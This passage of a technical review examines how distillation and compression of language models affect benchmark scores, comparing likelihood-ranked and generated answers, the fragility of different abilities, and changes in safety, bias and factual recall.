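The likelihood scores and the written scores also come from different programs, lm-evaluation-harness and EvalScope, which use different prompts. The teacher's own ARC-Challenge score rises from 55.0 with the first to 87.7 with the second, probably because the prompt for written answers lists the options. Biderman and colleagues saw Mixtral gain 25 points on that test from such a prompt change, with likelihood ranking used both times. So the student's difficulty may lie partly in choosing among listed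 options, not in writing. MMLU gives some support for this, because lm-evaluation-harness lists the options for that test, and Goldstein and colleagues report 65.7% for the student and 71.7% for the teacher under likelihood ranking. The 0.2 average doesn't include that six-point gap.

The student may also have lost some of the teacher's chat behavior during training, since ordinary web text contains few conversations. It might then retain the information needed to answer a question but fail to give the answer in the form the program requires.

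Neither explanation is likely to account for the whole drop on GSM8K, which is not multiple choice. In a separate test, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, found that the student scored 27.4% on GSM8K, against 91.9% for the teacher. On MATH-500, which has harder problems, the student scored 24.0% and the teacher 76.4%. The student's two GSM8K scores differ by ten points, which shows how much test settings matter, but the gap to the teacher is much larger.

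Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, ran both kinds of test in lm-evaluation-harness, so the software no longer differed. A QRWKV6-7B model again fell far short of its teacher on written answers. It also clearly trailed the teacher on six likelihood tests that included MMLU, so the near-tie depends on which likelihood tests are averaged.

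Goldstein and colleagues, who made the student, also tested some of their models on GSM8K, HumanEval and long-text retrieval, and wrote that the results showed limitations on complex, long tasks. Kostelec and colleagues are therefore a little unfair to describe them as having tested the student only by likelihood. But a reader who saw only the main comparison would have had little warning of these limitations.

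### Twelve versions of a small student

To find out which training choices matter, Kostelec and colleagues made their own hybrid students from Qwen3-0.6B. They kept 7 of its 28 attention layers and replaced the rest with Kimi Delta Attention, which has a fixed-size memory. They trained the students first on web text and then on instructions with answers written by Qwen3 models.

In this last stage, the researchers compared distillation with plain fine-tuning, in which the student learns only from the token that actually comes next. They also varied the length of training and whether the loss covered the prompts or only the answers. The table shows four of the twelve resulting students, each trained on 750 million tokens in this stage. The HellaSwag columns give each student's likelihood and written scores.

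| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag, likelihood | HellaSwag, written | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 24.7 | 47.3 | 39.0 | 57.5 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned, prompts and answers | 18.6 | 48.0 | 21.9 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned, answers only | 37.5 | 46.1 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| Distilled, prompts and answers | 28.9 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 10.5 | 20.1 |
| Distilled, answers only | 37.1 | 45.0 | 32.3 | 37.9 | 25.0 |

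The student with a perplexity of 18.6 looks better than its teacher, but it scores 0.6% on HumanEval, equivalent to one of 164 problems. Another student has twice that perplexity but scores 25.0%. Across all twelve students, the fine-tuned ones score below 5% and the distilled ones above 15%, although the two groups' perplexities overlap.

There is no strong reason to expect LAMBADA perplexity to track programming ability. When training covered prompts as well as answers, the fine-tuned students beat the distilled students on GSM8K at every training length, an exception to the paper's statement that distillation is consistently better in generation.

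Random sampling widened some of the gaps between the students and the teacher. The main tests drew tokens at random, with settings that favour the more probable ones. When the models always picked the most probable token instead, one fine-tuned student gained 9 points on ARC-Easy, while the teacher gained about 1. But even with this method, no fine-tuned student scored above 1.2% on HumanEval, so random sampling doesn't explain the failure there.

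In another experiment, the researchers froze the student's remaining attention layers during the last stage, so that training couldn't change them. This raised the average written score by 5.2 points and the average likelihood score by 0.4, according to the paper, though the printed likelihood scores give about 0.5. The two averages include different tests, but on the four tests they share, the written score still rose much more than the likelihood score, by 6.7 points compared with 0.6.

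The meaning of the gain in written answers is less certain. Without freezing, the student's written answers scored 17.5% on HellaSwag and 40.7% on WinoGrande. With freezing, they scored 23.7% and 47.5%, still below the 25% and 50% expected from guessing among four options and two. Scores this low suggest that many outputs didn't contain a readable choice, so freezing may have mainly helped the student state an answer. Likelihood ranking can't detect that kind of failure, because the program makes the choice for the model.

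Likelihood-ranking scores also have little room to fall in such a small model. The teacher scores only 55.5% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, so a student that had lost all ability on the task would score only about 5 points lower. This is one reason to expect larger likelihood gaps in stronger models. But the 7-billion-weight student's teacher scored well above chance on all four tests, and the likelihood gap was still tiny.

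### What a controlled comparison would need

The paper by Kostelec and colleagues mostly tests likelihood ranking, not the perplexity of running text, despite the claim in its title that perplexity lies. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) gives a more direct example by comparing two hybrid students of the same teacher that differ in how their new layers were initialized. Their perplexities are 12.05 and 11.92, but they score 41.1% and 46.5% on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, and 34.6% and 42.1% on MMLU. The student with lower perplexity does better on both tests, but the 1% difference in perplexity doesn't indicate how much better.

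A controlled comparison would test teacher and student in the same program, with the same questions, answer options and chat format. For each question, the program would first rank the options by likelihood and then let the model write an answer. It would count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and either pick the most probable token every time or average over many samples. It would also measure both models' perplexity on ordinary text and on correct worked solutions. Researchers could then trace a failure in generation to the scoring, the prompt or the model's own errors. They would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since nearly all the controlled results so far come from students with about 0.6 billion weights.

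### Losing earlier text before common sense

Hybrid students have a further weakness that short multiple-choice questions rarely expose. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key works like a label and the value holds the content. To look something up, the layer compares a query with all the keys and reads mainly the values whose keys match. A layer with a fixed-size memory adds all the pairs into one table instead. In the simplest version, the table *S* and the result of reading it with a query *q* are

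$$S=\sum_i k_i v_i^{\top},\qquad q^{\top}S=\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i^{\top}.$$

If the query exactly matches one key of length 1, the layer returns the right value plus a portion of every other value whose key overlaps with the query. Keys with 128 dimensions, the size Kostelec and colleagues use, allow at most 128 entries with no overlap, so the layer can't store a separate entry for each token in a text of several thousand tokens without some of them overlapping. Newer designs let old entries fade or overwrite them, which reduces the interference but discards information.

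Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, measured the effect by distilling two 3-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, into students that kept anywhere from one attention layer to all but one. Students with a single attention layer scored close to their teachers on average across five commonsense tests, but RULER scores kept rising as students kept more attention layers.

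The commonsense questions are short, so a model doesn't need to look back far to answer them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window, which lets each layer look back only a fixed number of tokens. A window of 16 tokens was enough to recover strong commonsense scores, but RULER scores depended heavily on the window's size. Commonsense scores are therefore a poor measure of how well hybrid students handle the long inputs that engineers build them for.

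The most extreme case is QRWKV6-7B, a student with no attention layers. When Raje and colleagues tested retrieval of short pieces of information hidden in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the teacher retrieved all of them and the student retrieved 0.1%. Keeping some attention layers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The hybrid student that Kostelec and colleagues trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens retrieved a number hidden in natural prose 98.6% of the time at 16,000 tokens, but only 58.4% at 32,000 and 26.4% at 64,000. Its teacher retrieved the number at least 99% of the time at all three lengths.

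The choice of which attention layers to keep also matters. Li and colleagues first replaced all of them, then restored one layer at a time, retrained briefly, and measured the KL divergence from the teacher. They kept the layers that reduced it most. A student of Qwen2.5-7B with a quarter of the attention layers scored 85.8% on RULER, compared with 94.5% for its teacher and 81.6% for a student whose layers were chosen by an earlier method. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did much worse, scoring 54.1% compared with 87.4% for its teacher.

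KL divergence on ordinary web text helped to preserve recall, which is a point in favour of likelihood-based measures. Choosing layers by the rise in perplexity when each one is removed worked less well, though the comparison is not quite even because the KL method retrains the student before measuring and the perplexity method doesn't. Kostelec and colleagues also tried the KL method on their small model. It gave the lowest divergence of the five methods they compared, but their own search had a higher average on seven tests (46.7% against 45.9%), a difference due entirely to one Chinese-language test.

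### Training on the student's own text

A fixed-size memory makes exposure bias worse because when a student writes a wrong token, the error enters the memory it uses for every later prediction. Raje and colleagues designed OPAL to train students with this kind of memory. They replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B and in MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model, and trained each student on about 1 billion tokens of fixed text. Each student then wrote 2 billion tokens, and training minimized the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at every token it wrote. The continuations started at 512 tokens and doubled whenever progress stalled, up to about 32,000.

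Both students matched their teachers on retrieval but scored lower on mathematical reasoning. The Qwen student averaged 67.6% on mathematical reasoning, which is 83% of its teacher's 81.1%. The MiMo student averaged 72.2%, which is 93% of its teacher's 77.3%. The losses were larger on hard problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, the Qwen student solved 52.5% of problems on a single attempt, while its teacher solved 73.8%.

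The full recovery of retrieval owes something to practice, since the training included artificial retrieval tasks much like the test. For reasoning, there is a more careful comparison. Raje and colleagues took the same partly trained Qwen student and continued its training for 400 million tokens on different text:

| Text used in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 87.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
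| Teacher's | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Existing documents | 78.1 | 17.1 | 15.8 |

Training on the teacher's text was barely better than training on existing documents, which suggests that the benefit comes from learning to continue the student's own writing. The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the text, because the paper describes using forward KL for fixed-text training and reverse KL for on-policy training. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, but training on the student's own text gave the best results on all three tests.

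OPAL also reverses the usual pattern of losses. Its Qwen student kept 87% of its teacher's commonsense performance, while QRWKV6-7B kept nearly all of its teacher's. Anyone choosing between them by those scores would pick QRWKV6-7B, which can retrieve almost nothing from a long text.

*DistillLens* points out that on-policy training is slower because the student has to generate text during training. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes ways to reduce exposure bias without that slowdown. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to models quantized to very few bits.

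A student trained only on fixed text can also write well. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained their students this way, and their student of the base model Llama-3.1-8B matched or beat its teacher on at least half of the written tests. Every layer of their students combined a fixed-size memory with a sliding attention window. For the chat models, they trained separate students for mathematics, science, programming and conversation, on about 5 billion tokens each, and averaged the weights. The largest remaining losses were in retrieval from long texts and on some reasoning tests.

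Their training loss also put nine times as much weight on predicting the actual next token as on matching the teacher, and training only to match the teacher worked worse. Kostelec and colleagues instead found that adding even a small amount of next-token training lowered their student's scores on a Chinese knowledge test by 8.4 points. The two studies used different models, data and frozen layers, so neither result can be assumed to hold for another student.

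### When distillation favours reasoning

In the experiments at 0.6 billion weights, the best hybrid student kept 86% to 90% of its teacher's accuracy on knowledge tests but only 60% on GSM8K. Distillation does not always preserve facts better than reasoning, however. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found the opposite when distilling during mid-training. This stage comes between a model's first, longest training and its later training as an assistant, and in it the model continues to predict text from a smaller, carefully chosen collection.

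He et al. took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 60 billion, with or without a teacher. They tested reasoning and factual recall by having the model write its answers. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and forward KL, average reasoning scores rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, but factual recall fell from 30.3% to 29.0%. With reverse KL, reasoning reached 38.8% and recall fell to 28.5%.

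The researchers attribute the difference to the teacher's confidence. Ordinary training always pushes the student toward the token in the text, while distillation pushes it toward the teacher's probabilities. The teacher was usually confident about steps in mathematics and less confident about facts in general text. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of, but only 5% of those the teacher was least certain of. For these least certain facts, adding distillation roughly halved the push toward the correct answer.

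The trade-off depends on the stage of training. When students started from random weights, moderate distillation with forward KL improved both reasoning and recall. After the mid-trained models were trained further as assistants, the recall gap mostly closed, and with a 13-billion-parameter teacher it reversed. The study compares each student with the same model trained without a teacher, so it doesn't measure how much of the teacher's ability a student retains.

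Multiple-choice knowledge tests would not have shown the loss of recall. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and forward KL, the student's MMLU score rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, but its score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer without being given options, fell from 56.7% to 53.9%.

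## Which abilities compression removes first

An engineer with time for only a few task tests should run the ones most likely to show damage, but studies disagree about which those are. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that making a model more than 30% smaller, either by pruning it or by training a smaller one, clearly reduced its recall of facts from training, while models 60% to 70% smaller could still mostly use information supplied in the prompt. LLM-KICK also found that models lost factual recall before the ability to use information in the prompt. Von Rad and colleagues, however, found that compressed models kept their knowledge but lost multi-step reasoning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reported that compressed models kept a larger share of their obscure facts than of their well-known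 ones.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, since finding an answer in a prompt is easier than solving a problem in several steps. But they would lead an engineer to choose different tests.

### Knowledge kept, reasoning lost

*UNICOMP*, the comparison by von Rad and colleagues, covers seven compression methods and over 40 datasets. It uses 13 metrics, with four for performance, six for reliability and three for efficiency. The main experiments use the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Wanda and SparseGPT remove half of the weights, GPTQ and AWQ store weights in 4 bits, and SmoothQuant uses 8 bits throughout. The other two methods are forms of distillation. Before distillation, Minitron removes half of the model by deleting layers (the depth version) or narrowing each one (the width version). Low-Rank Clone instead shrinks the teacher's weights during distillation.

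For each test, the researchers divided the compressed model's score by the original's, then averaged these ratios within each ability. The table gives the percentages that Llama-3.1-8B retained:

| Method | Knowledge | Other languages and social bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| AWQ | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
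| GPTQ | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
| SmoothQuant | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| Minitron, depth | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Minitron, width | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

Every method kept more knowledge than reasoning. The gap ranges from about 10 points for SmoothQuant to 45 for the depth version of Minitron. The last column is the least certain because it comes from a single test of 300 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for Wanda's 73% runs from 52% to 94%.

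Qwen-2.5-7B lost less, retaining 90% of its knowledge and 79% of its reasoning with Wanda, and 99% of both with GPTQ. With GPTQ, Llama's reasoning loss was mainly on one test, MATH-500, where its score fell from 30.2% to 19.8%. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors may accumulate over long solutions, but Qwen's GPTQ result shows that this doesn't happen in every model. The student model made from Qwen-2.5-7B with Low-Rank Clone retained 92% of knowledge and 57% of reasoning.

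Model size also matters. Wanda cut the GSM8K score of the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights from 41.3% to 4.8%, while the score of the model with 14 billion weights fell only from 89.3% to 79.0%.

The most striking mismatch between perplexity and benchmark scores is in Qwen3-32B. SparseGPT raised its WikiText perplexity from 7.02 to 7.91 and cut its GSM8K score from 71.7% to 0.8%. Wanda raised perplexity more, to 8.69, but left the GSM8K score at 72.6%. An engineer choosing by perplexity would have picked the SparseGPT version despite its near-zero GSM8K score. That version may have failed to write usable answers rather than to solve the problems, since the 14-billion-weight model still scored 78.4% after the same treatment.

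To check whether the pattern depends on where pruning happens, the researchers pruned only certain parts of Llama, removing just under 10% of all weights each time. The model always kept at least 93% of its knowledge but at most 21% of its reasoning. These figures add little support for the pattern because they are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which removing about five times as many weights left at least 40% of reasoning.

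The compression methods differed in how much memory and speed they gained in return for these losses. Removing half of Llama's weights without a fixed pattern saved no memory and raised its speed by only about 2%. Storing the weights in 4 bits shrank the model from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB and did much less damage. The depth-pruned version of Minitron was nearly twice as fast as the original, but von Rad and colleagues estimate that making it took about 140 hours on 256 graphics processors.

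#### Calibrating on reasoning problems

Von Rad and colleagues also replaced the usual calibration text from the web with equal numbers of training examples from GSM8K, MATH and the harder ARC science questions. Llama pruned with SparseGPT then scored 55.0% on GSM8K instead of 36.9%. Its MMLU score rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, even though the calibration text contained no MMLU questions. Qwen's largest gain was on MATH-500, from 43.2% to 59.0%.

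With the new calibration text, Llama still scored far below its original 76.8% on GSM8K. The new text also did not consistently improve reasoning with AWQ, and it lowered the HellaSwag score of the AWQ version of Qwen from 79.6% to 54.7%. An engineer who changes the calibration text therefore has to retest the abilities that the new text doesn't cover.

### Safety, fairness and privacy

*UNICOMP* tests reliability on 30 datasets. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, models that kept more of their performance also tended to keep more of their truthfulness, robustness and ethical judgment, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. The correlations for safety (–0.04), fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not statistically significant. Seventeen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relation for fairness or privacy, but measuring performance is not a safe substitute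 for testing them.

The GPTQ version of Llama kept 99.9% of its knowledge, but its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 87% to 37%. The jailbreak figure may be unreliable, because the automatic classifier that judged the replies agreed with human judges on only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples. Several different models also have jailbreak scores that are identical to two decimal places, which is odd for a test with 1,300 prompts.

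The evidence on refusing harmful requests is firmer, because the classifier agreed with human judges on all 13 examples checked. The refusal score fell from 87% in Llama to 36% in the depth version of Minitron. That model's overall safety retention was still 86%, because its scores on the other two safety tests rose slightly.

Wu and colleagues found that an average can also hide changes in social bias. They measured how often a model preferred the stereotyped version of sentences that link pronouns to occupations. One 3-bit quantization method raised this preference by about 6 percentage points for male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 for female pronouns, but the overall score hardly changed.

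### Well-known and obscure facts

Wu and colleagues mainly tested factual recall. They applied 11 compression methods at various strengths to three chat models with 8 or 9 billion weights, then asked the models questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000. They split the questions into equal thirds by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of each question's subject.

The original models were roughly 30 points more accurate on the best-known third of subjects than on the others. Most compressed models were still most accurate on that third, but they had lost a larger share of their original accuracy there. Wu and colleagues measured this by calculating the share of accuracy each model retained on each third, then subtracting the share it retained overall. A model that retains 80% of its accuracy overall, 90% on obscure subjects and 75% on well-known ones would have differences of +10 and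 –5 points. Retention was higher on the obscure third than on the well-known third in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. With 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant, the differences stayed within about 5 points, but with fixed-pattern pruning, models retained 23 to 40 points more on the obscure third than they did overall.

The pattern was weaker on Head-to-Tail, a second set of questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. There the obscure group came out ahead in 82 of the 105 combinations.

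Even mild compression made Llama lose many correct answers. Of the PopQA questions that the original model answered correctly, the compressed model got 22% wrong after 4-bit GPTQ, 23% after Wanda removed 30% of the weights, and 35% after ShortGPT deleted 5% of the layers. Llama's perplexity rose from 7.13 to 8.45, 9.29 and 9.89 respectively, which doesn't quite support Wu and colleagues' statement that standard metrics suggest minimal damage at these settings. An engineer would notice those increases, but could not tell from them how many correct answers the model had lost.

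#### Confidence in newly wrong answers

If a compressed model's confidence dropped whenever it lost a fact, a program could flag the doubtful answers, making the model less risky to use. To test whether confidence drops this way, Wu and colleagues took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each written answer and used a fifth of the questions to convert it into an estimated chance of being right. They then looked at answers that were correct before compression and wrong afterward.

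Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in these answers was about 0.4 to 0.6. For Llama with 4-bit GPTQ, it was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for well-known ones, but other models didn't consistently show that difference. A well-calibrated model is wrong half the time when its confidence is 0.5, so that value isn't excessive in itself. In practice, though, such answers are a problem because they look much like correct ones.

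Confidence fell almost to zero in some badly damaged models, such as Llama with 2-bit GPTQ, which lost 97% of its correct answers. Calibration error, usually measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy, often fell in these models because both had collapsed. Engineers therefore need to check accuracy before treating a lower calibration error as an improvement.

### The fragility exponent

Studies that disagree about what fails first usually differ in how they damage the model, which tasks they test and how they score the answers, all at once. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, varied these separately. They damaged eight chat models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the compression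 methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

Each model was tested on 16 tasks, including adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in the prompt, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from familiar benchmarks. Every task came in four formats. In the first, a program ranked the listed answers by the likelihood the model assigned to each. In the others, the model wrote the answer alone, wrote it inside JSON (a structured data format), or wrote it twice, separated by a comma.

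Scores first need a correction for guessing. If a model guesses among four options, it gets 25% right, so a fall from 85% to 55% removes half of its real ability, not 35%. For a task in a given format *m*, let *a*(0) be the original accuracy, *a*(*d*) the accuracy after damage *d*, and κ the accuracy expected from guessing. The share of ability that remains is

$$c_m(d)=\frac{a_m(d)-\kappa_m}{a_m(0)-\kappa_m}\approx e^{-n_m h(d)}.$$

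Here *h*(*d*) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and *n* is the fragility exponent, which depends on the task and format. If the strength is 0.5, the model keeps 78% of its ability on a task with an exponent of 0.5 and 37% on a task with an exponent of 2. If the strength doubles, it keeps 61% and 14%. More damage reduces the model's ability on every task, but the order of the tasks stays the same.

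This simple statistical model explained 70% to 95% of the variation for each combination of language model and damage. The order of the tasks also changed little from one kind of damage to another. Within a language model, the orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The orders under Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ had a median correlation of 0.875 with the same language model's order under random damage, even though these methods choose what to change by its effect on calibration text.

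### What makes an ability fragile

Wang and Bagci attribute the order in which compression removes abilities to three properties of a question, which they call axes: how securely the original model handles the task, how familiar the answer is, and how much the model has to write.

The answer margin, which is the average gap between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong one, measures how secure a model's answers are on a task. Tasks with small margins fail early under compression. Two tasks can have the same accuracy before compression even if one has a much smaller margin. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in task fragility, and in six of seven models it predicted the order in which tasks failed better than the original accuracy did.

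A short derivation explains why margins might matter so much. Suppose an answer has margin *m*, and damage shifts that margin by a random amount with typical size σ. The answer survives as long as the shift doesn't wipe out the margin, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio *m*/σ. Combined with the exponential formula above, this requires a power law, in which a task with typical margin μ has a fragility exponent

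$$n\propto\mu^{-\beta}.$$

The median estimate of β was 1.95. If β is 2, halving the margin quadruples the exponent. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so it is more certain that the exponent rises as the margin shrinks than that β has any exact value.

Extra steps also make a task more fragile. Addition problems became more fragile with each added number in all 20 combinations of model and damage that the researchers could compare.

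Compression removes some facts early and others late, so a study's findings about knowledge depend on which facts it tests. Capitals of well-known countries have large margins and are among the last things a model loses, while MMLU's knowledge questions are more fragile than the average task.

#### Familiar answers

Within a task, compression tends to first remove answers that are rare in training text. Wang and Bagci took the questions that the original model got right and counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The median correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for SciQ, a set of science questions. It was 0.08 for codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, as expected if frequency affects recall from memory.

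This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that obscure facts survived compression better. But they sorted questions by how famous the subject was, while Wang and Bagci sorted them by how common the answer was. A question about the occupation of a little-known senator has an obscure subject and a very common answer, "politician". For capitals, the frequency of the city's name predicted whether a fact survived even when the researchers held the frequency of the country's name constant, but the country's name had no such predictive value when they held the frequency of the city's name constant.

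Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues' retention figures include questions that the original model answered correctly by luck, for example with a common default answer. But Wu and colleagues also counted losses only among questions the original had answered correctly, and on PopQA the well-known third still usually lost more, though lucky answers could affect that count too. Wang and Bagci didn't test the PopQA data, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Someone could check it by counting how common PopQA's answers are.

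#### Why choosing outlasts writing

Likelihood ranking compares only the listed answers, so damage that pushes an unlisted token to the top doesn't change the score. When the model has to write the answer, each correct token must outrank every other token in the vocabulary, and a required format adds more tokens that must be exactly right.

The median fragility exponent under compression was 1.4 times as large for a plain written answer as for choosing an answer, 2.1 times as large for JSON and 6.5 times as large for writing the answer twice. Much of the difference between the written formats came from layout errors. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the "twice" format broke the layout, and 79% of those outputs still contained the correct answer. When the researchers gave credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output, the exponents under random damage were much closer together,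 at 1.45, 1.64 and 1.93 times the exponent for choosing.

Something similar happened in function calling, where a model writes a command for another program to run. About two thirds of the errors caused by damage were layout errors, and in most of those the model had named the right function and supplied the right values. Such commands would still fail in a real product, but a program can often repair the layout, so engineers should count layout errors separately from wrong answers.

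Producing JSON takes more layout tokens than writing an answer twice, so it should fail first, but it fails later. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations, and none accounted for this. The advantage of choosing an answer over simply writing one depends partly on the correction for guessing. When they assumed that written answers can't be right by chance, choosing was more robust in only five of eight models.

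Even so, format had the largest effect of the three axes. Averaged over all the damage, the share of ability remaining differed by 42 percentage points between the most robust and most fragile formats, by 33 points between the most and least secure quarters of the tasks, and by 17 points between the most and least familiar quarters of the answers. A study that tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions and reasoning with written answers could therefore find a large gap between the two that comes mostly from the format.

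### Rescoring the published results

Wang and Bagci re-examined 20 earlier studies and could recompute a ranking of abilities in 13 of them, either by correcting for guessing or by comparing tasks in the same format. In nine of the 13, the differences between abilities shrank, disappeared or reversed. In the layer-pruning study by Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, the gap between multiple-choice and written tests roughly halved.

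They didn't recompute *UNICOMP*'s results, but its published scores can be corrected for guessing in the same way. For the Llama model pruned with Wanda, knowledge retention falls from 84% to 72%, and on MMLU alone from 66% to 43%. The reasoning score also changes, because one of its three tests, GPQA-Diamond, asks graduate-level science questions with four options. The pruned model scored 23.3%, no better than guessing, yet this counts as 70% retention because the original scored only 33.3%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, where guessing hardly helps, the pruned model retained 25% of the original's score.

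Guessing therefore explains only part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning in *UNICOMP*. Test format could explain more of it, since von Rad and colleagues ranked listed answers for the knowledge tests but had the models write out their solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500. Format may also explain much of the conflict with LLM-KICK, whose trivia questions required written answers.

There is good evidence, though, that models with deleted layers really do lose arithmetic ability. Wang and Bagci cite a study by Gromov and colleagues in which removing a fifth of the layers cut the GSM8K score from 50.0% to 10.6%, while the MMLU score held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues' pruned models also failed at sums with one-digit answers. Neither result can be explained by the difference between choosing an answer and writing out a long one.

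### Predicting the damage

If abilities fail in a shared order, an engineer could measure that order once and forecast what the next compression will remove. Using only fragilities measured under random damage, Wang and Bagci predicted the exponents under the three compression methods with a median correlation of 0.81. They could also predict which individual facts would be lost, because a fact's survival under random damage correlated with its survival under compression (median 0.69 for Wanda, 0.71 for SparseGPT and 0.58 for GPTQ).

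To predict how much accuracy remains, the researchers tested each compressed model on four fixed tasks to estimate the strength of the damage, then applied the exponential formula to the other twelve. Suppose a model originally scored 85% on a four-option task with an exponent of 1.5, and the estimated strength is 0.4. Chance accuracy is 25%, so the original score was 60 points above chance. The formula predicts that the model keeps 55% of those points, for an accuracy of about 58%. The table compares several ways of making the prediction, with ranges covering the three compression methods.

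| Basis for the prediction | Median error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every ability declines equally | 20.0–21.3 |
| Original model's accuracy | 18.5–20.5 |
| Answer format alone | 17.1–17.5 |
| Original model's answer margins, with format | 13.3–14.2 |
| Fragility measured in other model families | 11.7–12.5 |
| Fragility measured in the same model | 11.0–11.8 |

Fragilities measured on other model families predicted almost as well as the model's own, so an engineer may not need to damage the model at random first. But Wang and Bagci registered a target error of at most 10 points before computing these predictions, and the error exceeded that for all three methods. They note that two runs of the same random damage differ by 11.7 points, which suggests that much better predictions may be impossible. The comparison isn't exact, since Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ give the same result on every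 run. An error of 11 points is far too large for deciding whether to accept a model, so the forecast is more useful for deciding what to test.

Perplexity did worse as a forecast. The researchers fitted a curve relating the rise in perplexity on a fixed text to the loss of short-answer ability in seven models, then used it to predict the loss in the eighth. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average loss. Perplexity scored –0.88 and KL divergence –0.15, both worse than guessing the average. The rate of layout errors in the "twice" format scored 0.38, below the registered target of 0.5.

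#### Where the shared order breaks down

Under GPTQ, different models lost abilities in different orders. The median correlation between two models' orders was 0.095, practically no agreement, compared with about 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT. Within a single model, the order under GPTQ still correlated with the order under random damage, at 0.53 to 0.90. An engineer using GPTQ therefore shouldn't assume that their model will first lose the same abilities that another model did.

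The forecasts are also less precise for mild compression, which is what most engineers use. When models kept at least 85% of their ability, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of losses was only 0.55 to 0.65.

Long answers are the most serious exception. Wang and Bagci tested four models on programming, instruction following, function calling and GSM8K with written reasoning, and compared each task's fragility ranking under random noise with its ranking under Wanda. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same rank, fewer than the 12 the researchers had required in advance. GSM8K became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. Tests with short answers can't replace tests of multi-step reasoning, so an engineer whose users need such reasoning has to test it directly.

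## Testing multi-hop and compositional reasoning after compression

To answer "Who was the wife of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to combine the fact that John Lennon performed the song with the fact that Yoko Ono was his wife. A compressed model that gets it wrong may have lost one of the facts, or it may retain both and fail to combine them. A multi-hop score alone doesn't show which problem occurred. Engineers can often make up for lost facts by supplying documents in the prompt, but a model that no longer combines facts may have trouble with the documents too, so it may need milder compression.

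### Scoring each hop separately

Researchers call each fact in such a question a hop, and the link between the facts, here Lennon, the bridge entity. To find out what a model has lost, the engineer asks it three questions, each in a fresh prompt: the first hop ("Who performed 'Imagine'?"), the second hop with the bridge entity named ("Who was John Lennon's wife?"), and the combined question. The combined answer counts only if the model got both single hops right. Lennon married twice, so a fair test would also accept Cynthia Powell. Asking each single hop in two wordings helps exclude lucky answers.

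Suppose an engineer does this with 1,000 questions and gets these results:

| | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both hops known | 800 | 720 |
| Combined answer also right | 480 | 288 |
| Composition rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of all 1,000 questions | 48.0% | 28.8% |

The score fell by 19.2 points. If the compressed model had lost only facts, it would still combine 60% of the 720 pairs it knows, or 432, which is a loss of 4.8 points. It combines only 288, and the missing 144 make up the other 14.4 points. With *K* for the share of questions on which a model knows both hops and *C* for its composition rate, the calculation is

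$$K_oC_o-K_cC_c=(K_o-K_c)\,C_o+K_c\,(C_o-C_c),$$

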